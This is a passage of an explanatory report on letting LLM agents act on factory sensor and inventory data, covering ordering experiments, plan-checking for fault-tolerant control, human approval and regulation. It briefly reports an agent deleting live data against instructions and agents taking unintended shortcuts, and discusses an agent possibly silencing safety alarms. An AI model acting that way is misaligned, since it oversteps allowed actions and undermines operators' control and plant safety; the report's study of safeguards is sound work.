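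These retail percentages do not transfer to factories. Shoppers steal goods and put them back in the wrong place, and cashiers sometimes scan one item several times in place of similar ones. Factories have little theft but a lot of scrap, rework and mislabeled bins, so their error rate could be higher or lower.

Small errors still grow the same way here, because the ordering rule causes the growth. Kang and Gershwin simulated a product that sold about 10 units a day, with a three-day delivery time and enough safety stock to keep unmet demand at 0.5 percent. When stock equal to 1 percent of demand disappeared unrecorded and nobody corrected the count for a year, 17 percent of demand went unmet. With a loss of 2.4 percent, more than half of demand went unmet.

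In the simulation, faster delivery made the result worse. With a loss of 1 percent and instant delivery, three-quarters of demand went unmet, and orders froze after 95 days on average. With two-day delivery, they froze after 349 days. Faster delivery meant the manager needed less safety stock to cover ordinary variation in sales, so the manager reduced it, and the unrecorded losses emptied the shelves sooner. A plant that shortens its delivery times and cuts its stock to match needs more accurate counts than before.

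Two cheap remedies helped a great deal in the simulation: counting the stock by hand twice a year, and subtracting the expected loss from the record each day. The second required a good estimate of the loss, since average stock more than doubled when the estimate was 2 percentage points too high. Extra safety stock was a poor substitute, because the reorder point had to rise from 41 to 73 to offset a loss of 1 percent.

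### One ordering system and 14 plants

A bad count for one bracket stops one line, but a plant's ordering software handles thousands of parts, and a company may run the same software for many plants. On August 28, 2023, the system that processes parts orders for Toyota's Japanese factories failed. Toyota said 28 lines across all 14 plants had stopped by the next day's evening shift.

The shutdown began with an error during maintenance the day before, when staff deleted and reorganized data in the ordering database on servers that had too little disk space. Toyota later explained that the backup ran on the same system and failed in a similar way. Staff moved the data to a larger server on August 29, and the plants began to reopen the next day. CarSifu's *Toyota plant shutdown happened during system update, say sources* cites a Reuters estimate that a full day's outage was equivalent to $356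 million in revenue, although a carmaker can recover some of that by building the missing cars later.

This stoppage shows only how much production can depend on one ordering system. It did not involve an AI agent, a cyberattack or a faulty sensor. The failure was also obvious, because orders stopped altogether. If a system kept sending orders based on wrong counts, the problem would be harder to notice because each order would look normal.

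### Experiments with agents that order stock

Researchers often test ordering decisions with the beer game, a management exercise from the 1960s. In it, four companies form a chain from retailer to factory, and each orders from the next and waits for delivery. Small changes in what customers buy tend to grow into large swings in orders at the factory, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

Agents can play this game well on average. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared them with more than 100 students in 12 classes. With shared information and spending limits, agents running on Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had total costs up to 80 percent lower than those of the student teams.

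Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. When Long and colleagues repeated an identical game 30 times with GPT-5 mini, the average cost was 3,927 and the worst was 8,644. In repeated games with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly varied, but the factory's varied widely. Taking a majority vote among 10 or even 100 answers for each decision did not help, which suggests that the model lacked a sound ordering policy rather than just making random slips. Giving each agent a spending limit cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25 percent. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that its agents were as short-sighted as people but made steadier decisions, so the instability may depend on the model and the setup.

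*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) found even larger swings in a similar game with three small models. With the same model and the same customer demand, the chain amplified that demand up to 17 times as strongly in one run as in another. The agents often ordered nothing for several turns and then placed a large order, although ordering in bulk saved them no money.

Amar also found that the software recorded a failed call to the AI model as a decision to order nothing. In the first round, this happened in 22 of 288 calls to one model. If an agent on the bracket line checked the stock once an hour and the same error occurred just as the count reached 60, the bin would be empty by the next check, and the line would wait 45 minutes for its delivery. Software that checked every minute would place the order only a minute late.

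The experiment closest to acting on an uncertain reading used a weather forecast. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026), four agents ran a supply chain that imported goods through a port. In some games, they received a warning that a typhoon had a 50 percent chance of closing the port, and four days later an update raised the chance to 70 percent or lowered it to 30 percent. These probabilities were accurate. Joo and colleagues compared the agents with a fixed rule that restores stock to a set level and adds extra stock at the importer in proportion to the stated risk.

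| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather, compared with the fixed rule | Change in expected cost from the warning | Extra units ordered when the risk rose to 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | – | −2.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4% | +17.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +16% | +26.3 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +44% | +61.9 | 46.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +77% | +169.4 | 33.1 |

Three of the four models ordered far more than the risk justified, and their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, although the port did not supply them directly. On average, the warning did not save any of the four chains money, even when the port closed. The test used only ten demand patterns, so the cost increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but the Opus and Sonnet chains paid more in all ten. Joo and colleagues ran every model at a low reasoning setting, and the same models might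 do better at a higher one. Still, the result is a caution for anyone who plans to label readings "uncertain" and let an agent work out the response, because an accurate label does not ensure a proportionate order.

An agent may also identify a problem correctly and then order stock badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems such as port congestion came and went. The models named 84 to 88 percent of the problems, usually within a week. Yet in games with long-lasting problems, the importer ran out of stock in 34 to 43 percent of the weeks in which the model had named a real problem. The severity of the problems explains part of that figure, since severe problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand.

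In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the port was congested but declined to order because 104 units were already on their way. Many of those units were stuck behind the congestion, and the importer had no stock for four weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure and bought so much protection that it cost more than the closure. Deb and Krishnan also summarize *AIM-Bench*, which tested models in five inventory settings and found that they shared human ordering biases. *AIM-Bench* (2025) itself includes the beer game as one way to look for these biases.

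In the games run by Long, Amar, Joo, Deb and their colleagues, the agents always received a correct count of the stock on hand. In a plant, the agents' ordering errors would add to any sensor errors.

### Comparison with existing automation

Trade publications often argue that agents make bad data more dangerous. IIoT World's *Cognitive Data Readiness for AI Agents*, a summary of an industry panel, says agents consume data "at machine speed, with no human in the loop" to fix it. RTInsights' *Addressing the Hidden Security Risks of AI Agents in Industrial Operations* (2025) says that, unlike traditional automation, agents adapt and act with some autonomy.

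Like the software it would replace, an agent can act quickly and without a person involved. A PLC acts on a stuck level sensor within milliseconds. Reorder software has sent orders without human review for decades, and the freeze that Kang and Gershwin described requires only a fixed rule and a wrong count. With the steel bin on the scale, a fixed rule and an agent that accepts the count would both order too late, and the line would stop for 5 minutes in either case. In Joy's robot-arm experiment, too, the AI planner and the fixed script succeeded in exactly the same runs.

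*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested an established ordering rule and an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 1,320 inventory problems. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with no stock left over. In a third of the problems, each order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving. The rule kept counting lost orders as on their way, which has the same effect as overcounting stock, and it scored 0.154. The model could work out that an order was lost, and it scored 0.353. When deliveries were reliable and demand was stable, however, the rule scored 0.802 and the model 0.653, partly because the model reacted to random variation as if demand had changed.

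The test with lost orders somewhat favors the model, because no factory loses a quarter of its orders and an engineer could make the rule write off an order after a certain delay. Kang and Gershwin tested a similar fix, which resets the count to zero when a product that normally sells every day sells nothing. On the bracket line, a program could raise an alarm whenever the line has stopped for lack of brackets while the record shows 60. It shouldn't reset the count automatically, because the line may have stopped for another reason and a reset would then trigger unneeded deliveries.

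Baek and colleagues got their best overall score, 0.538, when the model received the rule's recommendation and could decide whether to follow it. Other comparisons with fixed rules are less favorable to agents. In the typhoon experiment, all four models had higher costs than the rule, even in normal weather. In STOCKTAKE, two models beat a rule that ignored every warning sign and two did worse. In MANGO Arena, chains run by agents earned less than scripted ones in five of six comparisons.

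The claim that agents make matters worse is therefore too general. For a line with steady use and mostly correct counts, a fixed rule is probably better for calculating orders, because it costs less to run and gives the same answer every time. An agent could help when the rule's assumptions have failed, for example by noticing that a line has stopped while its parts bin is recorded as full.

The stronger argument against agents is that they can spread an error further than reorder software can. Software that reorders brackets based on a wrong count can only order them at the wrong time. An agent with access to the production schedule might use the same count to accept a rush job, cancel a delivery and move workers to another line.

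### From a stoppage to an injury

Most of the harm described so far is lost production. If the bracket line is idle for five minutes, it makes five fewer products, which the plant can make up with overtime. A stopped line is often safer than a running one, but people can get hurt by what they or the machines do after it stops.

**Skipped inspections.** Suppose a delivery takes 45 minutes, including 10 for inspecting the brackets, and an overcount of 20 is about to stop the line for 5 minutes. If the store skips the inspection, the brackets arrive after 35 minutes and the line never stops. The production figures look normal, and the wrong count stays hidden. If the bracket holds a seat or a brake line, a defective one may injure a customer months later, and an investigator would have little reason to check the scale that produced the wrong count.

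**Hurried restarts.** Operators have to check equipment before restarting it, and the checks lengthen the stoppage. The Texas City explosion happened while operators were restarting a unit whose level reading was badly wrong. An agent could add to the pressure to hurry if it keeps recalculating the cost of the delay, or if it reports that a machine is ready because the last repair order is marked closed. The technician who closed the order may still be reaching into the machine to collect a tool.

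A robot usually works in a fenced cell, and the control software needs to know whether anyone is inside. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes agents that run a simulated production line, where the software makes each machine's operations available to them according to the reported state of the factory. In a real cell, a sensor that wrongly reports "empty" could make a movement command available while a person is inside.

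A separate safety system should prevent the injury. The cell's gate normally has a switch that cuts power to the robot, and a technician who enters for a repair puts a personal padlock on the power supply, which an agent cannot remove. The protection is lost if the safety system uses the same sensor as the agent. As an invented example, suppose an ordinary sensor misses a person once in 1,000 entries and an independent gate switch fails once in 10,000. If the failures are unrelated, both occur together once in 10 million entries, compared with once in 1,000 if the sensor is the only protection.

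Repeated false alarms can lead to an injury, even though each one errs on the side of caution. A sensor that often reports a person in an empty cell stops the robot unnecessarily, and on a line with 15 minutes of spare parts, a few such stops use up the reserve. Staff then have a reason to bypass the sensor, which prevents the lost production but also removes the protection for the next person who walks in.

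Smart Industry's *Where AI belongs in OT* (2026), an opinion piece by a security consultant, argues that using AI to recommend maintenance schedules adds very little operational risk, while using it to adjust production settings requires much stricter control. The ranking is sensible, but "very little" is too strong. If a stuck vibration reading leads an agent to recommend postponing maintenance on a press, and a busy supervisor agrees, the press may fail while someone is standing next to it.

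These routes to injury are inferred from how plants work, not from accidents involving agents. RTInsights describes a hypothetical case in which false sensor data convinces an agent that an overheating machine is safe, but neither it, Smart Industry, nor IIoT World reports a case in which this happened. The ordering experiments were simulations, so a bad decision could cost money but not hurt anyone.

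## Limits on what an agent may do with device data

If a tank's level sensor sticks at 62 percent, an agent that can only report levels will repeat the error, but one that controls the inlet could cause an overflow. Plant operators can't rule out false readings, so they have to decide how much each agent may do with device data and what evidence about that data to require first.

### A scale of authority

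| What the agent may do | Tank example | Evidence about the data to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Report the level | Every reading arrives with its label, unit, time and status code |
| Advise | Recommend starting a batch | The plant has classified the sensor and validated its readings for this use, and whoever decides can see the readings |
| Change settings within fixed bounds | Move the setpoint between 60 and 80 percent | A second, independent measurement, a maximum age for readings, and an estimate of how wrong they could be |
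| Change control logic | Rewrite the rule that opens the inlet valve | Tests of the new logic with missing, outdated and false readings as well as correct ones |
| Perform a safety function | Decide when to close the emergency valve | Dedicated sensors and fixed, tested logic, which rules out an LLM agent |

Reading carries the least risk, because the agent can work on a copy of the data that the plant pushes out and needs no connection back to the PLC. The copy could even include TX-17, the unclassified temperature sensor near the tank, if its readings are labeled "unclassified" and the plant accepts the risk of disclosing them. Somebody should find out what TX-17 measures before an agent gives advice based on it.

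If a planning agent approves a batch and the planner passes the approval on without checking it, the agent has in effect started the batch, even though it only gave advice. A plant should therefore judge an agent's authority by what happens when nobody intervenes. An agent that sends purchase orders without review counts as changing settings within bounds, even if it never touches a PLC. Its bounds would be a maximum quantity and price.

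Bounds limit what the agent can request, but a faulty sensor can still take the process beyond them. Suppose the setpoint may not exceed 80 percent, and the tank has the spare sensor whose range is 6.2 meters instead of 5. The PLC keeps filling until the sensor shows 80, when the true level is:

80 × (6.2 ÷ 5) = 99.2 percent

The alarm at 90 percent does not sound because it uses the same reading. To choose a safe upper bound, an engineer has to take the highest acceptable true level and subtract the largest error the plant's checks could miss.

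Software outside the agent has to enforce the bounds, because an agent may disregard a written instruction. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an agent that deleted a company's live data while trying to fix a problem, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands. In CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), five US agencies recommend separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. The tank's agent could then read the level and write the setpoint, and the PLC would reject any other read or write.

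A change to control logic needs more evidence because the new logic will act on every future reading, including false ones. CISA and its partners advise a formal process for any change to an OT system, in which engineers, safety staff, operators and maintenance staff each review the change, a manager authorizes it, and someone makes a full backup before and after. An agent could draft new logic for review, but if it rewrote the logic several times a day, there would be no time for the reviews.

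A plant should also be able to reduce an agent's authority. In Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agencies from five countries recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages and withdrawing permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. A plant could also withdraw permissions when device data becomes less reliable. If the tank's second level sensor fails, software could remove the agent's permission to write the setpoint until a technician repairs the sensor. This works only if the system checks permissions before every action. The agencies warn that a system that checks them only at startup may keep relying on an approval that no longer holds.

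### Checking a plan before execution

Two papers from 2026 develop a way for an agent to change settings without controlling the equipment directly. Both concern fault-tolerant control, which keeps a process running safely after something breaks. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested a system that works as follows:

1. Conventional monitoring software detects a fault and identifies it.
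2. A planning agent receives the relevant facts about the plant from a knowledge graph and chooses an operating state to move to.
3. A second agent chooses the valve, pump or setpoint changes that would get there.
4. A simulation applies those changes to a model of the plant with the same fault.
5. Fixed rules check the outcome against the plant's limits, its interlocks (rules that block an action in unsafe conditions) and the time allowed for recovery.
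6. If the plan passes, it goes to the plant's ordinary controls. If it fails, the agents receive the reason and try again.
7. If no plan passes within a set number of attempts or a time limit, a fixed safety procedure takes over.

The companion paper, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), compares two kinds of check. A symbolic check tests a plan against a description of the plant, for example whether a named valve exists and whether the next operating state is reachable. This takes almost no time, so an agent can have many attempts, but a symbolic check would accept a temperature setpoint that the cooling system cannot reach. A simulation would reveal that problem, but it takes longer, so the agent gets fewer attempts. This makes specific feedback, such as which limit the plan broke and by how much, more important.

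The first test plant was a simulation of a laboratory mixing unit in Hamburg, with four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump. The agents had to choose a route for the liquid and switch equipment on or off. The second was a simulated stirred-tank reactor, a vessel in which chemicals react while a jacket removes heat. In the reactor, conventional controllers ran the valves and pump, and the agents could only adjust the setpoints for temperature, level and inflow. Each model completed ten runs per fault.

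| Test plant | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | 60 of 60 runs, average 32.7 seconds | 51 of 60 runs, average 40.7 seconds |
| Stirred-tank reactor | 28 of 30 runs, average 51.9 seconds | 23 of 30 runs, average 43.3 seconds |

The mixing totals include ten more runs per model than the detailed results, which cover five faults and 50 runs per model. The extra runs may be trials without a fault. On the listed faults, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of 50 runs. In the reactor tests, Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the fixed safety procedure had to take over, so a failed run did not necessarily mean the plant was unsafe.

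In one successful reactor run, deposits reduced the cooling jacket's ability to remove heat. The temperature kept rising even with the cooling valve fully open, so the agent reduced the inflow, which lowered both output and heat. GPT-4o-mini did worst when the cooling valve stuck almost closed. It succeeded in only four of ten runs because it kept proposing settings that failed the check. The check stopped these plans, but the feedback didn't help the model enough to find settings that passed.

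GPT-4o-mini also failed four of the ten mixing runs with a faulty sensor, sending liquid through the bypass when the normal route was still usable. The experiment assumed that the monitoring software had already located the fault, so neither model had to find it. The simulation could test plans only against faults that somebody had modeled in advance. The results therefore show how well the agents respond to a correct diagnosis, but little about how they handle unannounced sensor errors. Both models are small and old, so current ones would probably plan better.

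Each decision by a model took only two to three seconds. Retrieving data, running the simulation and repeating steps took most of the remaining time. A delay of 50 seconds is acceptable for the tank, whose level can rise by at most 1 percentage point a minute, but far too long for a pressure surge that lasts a tenth of a second. In the tutorial, Vyas and colleagues advise against the method when a process needs a response within milliseconds or when existing rules cover the likely faults.

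According to the tutorial, building the knowledge graph is the most work in setting up such a system, since people have to collect drawings, limits and interlock lists for each plant and review the safety-critical parts. Because a cloud provider may change a model without notice, Vyas and colleagues recommend using a fixed model version, replaying recorded faults after every update, and logging each proposal with the data behind it, the result of the check and the outcome.

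### A checker that uses the same sensor

The tutorial's equations reveal a weakness in this design. In simplified form, the agent's plan a and the checker's verdict z are:

a = A(x, f)

z = V(x, a, M)

Here x is the state of the plant, f is the detected fault, and M is the plant model. Both steps use the same x, which is exact in a simulation but only estimated from sensors in a real plant. An error in that estimate therefore affects both the plan and the check.

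Suppose the tank's sensor sticks at 62 percent while the true level is 80, and nobody has detected the fault. The agent proposes adding 10 cubic meters, which would raise the level by 20 percentage points. The checker simulates a rise from 62 to 82 percent and approves the addition because 82 is below the limit of 90. The true level would rise from 80 to 100 percent.

Improving the checker does little about such errors. As an invented example, suppose a false reading makes an unsafe plan look safe in 1 percent of decisions. In the other 99 percent, the agent proposes an unsafe plan 5 percent of the time and the checker misses 5 percent of those. The share of decisions in which the system approves an unsafe plan is:

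0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.25 percent

With a checker that misses 0.5 percent of unsafe plans, the share falls to 1.02 percent, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the sensor.

A second AI agent has the same limitation if it queries the same historian. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having redundant agents check each other's outputs and confirming critical facts against multiple sources. The second suggestion is more valuable for device data. The checker could estimate the tank's level from the last dipstick measurement and the flows since then. If the estimate is 80 percent and the sensor shows 62, it could simulate the plan from both levels and reject it if either run crosses the limit. This check will sometimes block a safe plan because the flow meter is wrong.

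Checking should also continue after the plan starts. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act physically, argues that one check in advance is not enough because the same action can have very different results in different physical states. In the tank example, the inlet adds 1 percentage point a minute. After three minutes, the simulation predicts 65 percent, but the stuck sensor still shows 62. If the sensor is normally accurate to within 2 points, this 3-point gap reveals a problem while the true level is only 83 percent, and the PLC can close the valve.

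This later check catches a stuck sensor without a second instrument but, like the flow balance, it misses a constant error.

### What a human approver can verify

Requiring a person to approve each action helps only if that person has information the agent lacks. If the agent asks to add 10 cubic meters, the operator's screen shows the same 62 percent that the agent read. To check the level independently, the operator needs a second sensor, the flow totals or a dipstick. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. In the telemetry experiments, agents added accurate details to false diagnoses, which made the diagnoses more convincing. A request for approval should therefore show the reading's time, its status and any conflicting measurement.

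The operator also needs enough time, which a plant can estimate in advance. If the level could already be 80 percent, the limit is 90 and the tank fills at 1 percentage point a minute, the operator has:

(90 − 80) ÷ 1 = 10 minutes

A five-minute dipstick measurement fits in the time available, but a 15-minute one does not unless the valve stays closed until the operator has finished. Waiting can also interrupt just-in-time production. The bracket line has 15 minutes of spare parts, so a 20-minute wait for a supervisor to approve an order would stop it for five minutes. Designers have to decide what happens if nobody answers. The default for the tank could be to leave the valve closed, while for the brackets, a standard order of 60 might be safer than none.

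If an agent sends an operator 40 approval requests in an eight-hour shift and each takes three minutes to check properly, checking them takes two hours. An operator with other work will probably start approving them by habit.

False alarms have a similar effect, and they can outnumber real ones even when a detector is accurate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 checks a day and one involves a real fault. If it catches that fault but also raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the other checks, the operator receives about 11 alarms a day, ten of them false. CISA warns that such errors distract operators, add to their mental load and can lead to further mistakes. It advises plants to compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of real faults rather than judge it by accuracy alone.

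Requiring approval for fewer, well-chosen actions would protect a plant better than requiring it for every action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, and requiring approval where an error would do serious harm or be hard to undo. Changing a setpoint from 70 to 71 is usually easy to reverse, but mixing two batches of chemicals is not. The Directorate and its partners also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that accepts a false reading of 62 percent does not detect any danger in its plan, so it would have no basis for requesting approval.

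### Why a safety system needs its own sensors

The tank's float switch is separate from its level sensor so that one fault cannot both cause an overflow and disable the protection against it. At Buncefield, both the gauge and the independent switch failed, so separate sensors also need regular tests.

An agent is a poor substitute for a float switch and relay, even with a separate sensor. The switch and relay close the valve the same way every time, and a technician can test them by lifting the float. An LLM's responses can vary, and no practical test can cover everything it might do.

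The safety system also needs protection from commands. In the zero-trust guide, CISA and its partners recommend separating safety systems from control systems on the network, so that an attacker who takes over one cannot disable the other. They note that a plant that detects an intruder on its safety network can limit the harm to lost money by shutting down. Separating the systems would also stop an agent from silencing a safety alarm that interrupts production.

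A plant may still let an agent read a copy of the safety sensors' signals through a one-way connection. This gives a checker some independent evidence, though a float switch shows only whether the liquid has reached it. The agent's bounds should also leave a margin below the safety limit. With the wrong-range sensor and a setpoint of 80, the tank would fill to 99.2 percent and probably trip the float switch every time, so the plant would be using its last protection for routine control.

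### What a fallback requires

When an agent fails, the obvious response is to switch it off and return to the previous way of working. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems, and including AI failures in safety and incident plans. But the right fallback depends on what has failed:

| Failure | Possible fallback | A response that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The connection to a cloud agent | The PLC continues with a setpoint known to be safe | Keeping the agent's last setpoint, which may have suited only the previous batch |
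| The agent's judgment | A fixed control or ordering rule | Asking another agent that uses the same model |
| The level sensor | A second sensor, or manual control with a dipstick | Switching off only the agent, because the PLC uses the same sensor |
| The PLC | The safety system, then manual valves or a shutdown | Sending new commands through the PLC |

If engineers have kept the PLC's original logic, the PLC can take over from an agent immediately. The zero-trust guide also advises designing each section of the network so that critical functions keep running without outside connections. For the bracket line, a simple fallback would be to keep a set of order cards and train workers to use them.

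Manual operation is much harder to sustain. Only 15 percent of respondents in SANS's 2026 survey said they could fully sustain it beyond 48 hours, and agents could reduce that ability further. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, and a plant that uses AI to cover staff shortages may also have too few people to operate manually. A plant could test whether it can by running a shift without the agent during a quiet period, with a safe shutdown ready if the trial goes badly.

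### Official guidance and its legal force

CISA and its eight partner agencies took the clearest position on safety in their voluntary December 2025 guidance, writing that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their reasons were that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions on its own and that it can invent plausible but false information. For control more generally, they recommend limiting AI's active role unless a person is involved, which leaves room for an agent to adjust a setpoint under supervision.

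The zero-trust guide followed on April 29, 2026. Under zero trust, a system keeps checking what each user or program may do, even one already inside the network. The guide's recommendations are mainly for US government OT, but any plant can use them. They cover access in general, not AI agents in particular. According to the guide, proof of origin and protection against alteration matter more than secrecy for most OT messages. This advice fits device data especially well.

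The guidance on agents that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published on May 1, 2026, recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The guidance is intended for IT environments and refers readers to the December guidance for AI governance in OT. Taken literally, the recommendation would exclude most changes to control settings. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated it after an incident it linked to agents finding shortcuts their users did not intend.

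These recommendations could still become legally binding through contracts. Crowell & Moring point out that the US Department of Defense plans mandatory security requirements for the AI it buys, and that Congress told the department to draw on existing cybersecurity documents as far as feasible. Military suppliers might then have to follow recommendations that remain optional for other companies.

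NIST is planning a profile that will apply its voluntary framework for managing AI risks to critical infrastructure, such as power and water. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note of April 7, lists the needs the profile should address, including predictable behavior, graceful degradation (losing functions gradually instead of all at once) and fail-safe operation. The note sets no requirements and gives no test for deciding when a sensor reading is good enough for an agent to act on.

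Two EU laws impose binding duties, but their dates and scope have changed. The Machinery Regulation, which sets health and safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, applies from January 20, 2027, according to a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly. The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems based on their risk. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the EU gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. Stand-alone systems include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

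According to EUROGIP's workplace-risk publication *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the amending law will also move the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, which becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm writing before the law's adoption, said that the level of protection must remain equivalent and that manufacturers could rely on AI Act standards until machinery standards are ready.

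The date for those AI requirements is less certain than the date of the regulation itself. Paul Weiss, another law firm, listed machinery among the products with the August 2028 deadline in its summary of the agreed changes. A manufacturer planning to sell a machine with an AI safety function in 2027 should therefore check the final text rather than assume it has until 2028.

An agent that reads a historian and recommends when to order brackets would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because it performs no safety function. An agent that decides whether a robot cell is empty would be much more likely to fall within them. A vendor can't determine the classification just by calling its product an adviser. Paul Weiss notes that AI in a regulated product can be classified as high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, as well as because of its stated purpose.

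### The case for wider autonomy

People who favor giving agents more authority can point to the weaknesses of human control. Vyas and colleagues describe floods of alarms, incomplete evidence and expertise that varies between shifts. Conventional control handles the faults that engineers anticipated, but an unusual fault at night may leave one tired operator to combine drawings, procedures and dozens of readings. At Texas City, the plant had flow data that contradicted the level reading, but nobody compared the two. An agent could do so every minute. If it can also produce a tested recovery plan in under a minute, waiting for approval might let a small fault become a shutdown or an accident. The approval may add little protection if the operator has no independent information.

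This is a good argument for letting agents look for contradictions and prepare plans, but a weaker one for letting them act freely. The 2026 experiments did not compare the agents with human operators or conventional recovery software, so they don't show that agents would do better. The agents also received the diagnosis, which was the missing step at Texas City. The LLMs had no authority to carry out a plan that failed the checks, so the successes support using a restricted agent.

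Evidence from operation will also accumulate slowly. If a system handles n independent faults without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95 percent confidence. GPT-4.1-mini's 50 successful mixing runs with faults are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, a plant would need about 3,000 faults without a failure, which would take 58 years at one fault a week. Simulations can produce that many faults much sooner, but only of the kinds that somebody has modeled.

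Wider autonomy is easiest to justify where the permitted action can only make the process safer. A plant could let an agent reduce the tank's inflow without approval but require an independent level measurement before the agent increases it. A false reading might then leave a batch short, but the agent could not overfill the tank. Engineers would have to work out the safe direction for each process, because reducing the flow of coolant to a hot reactor would make the reactor less safe.
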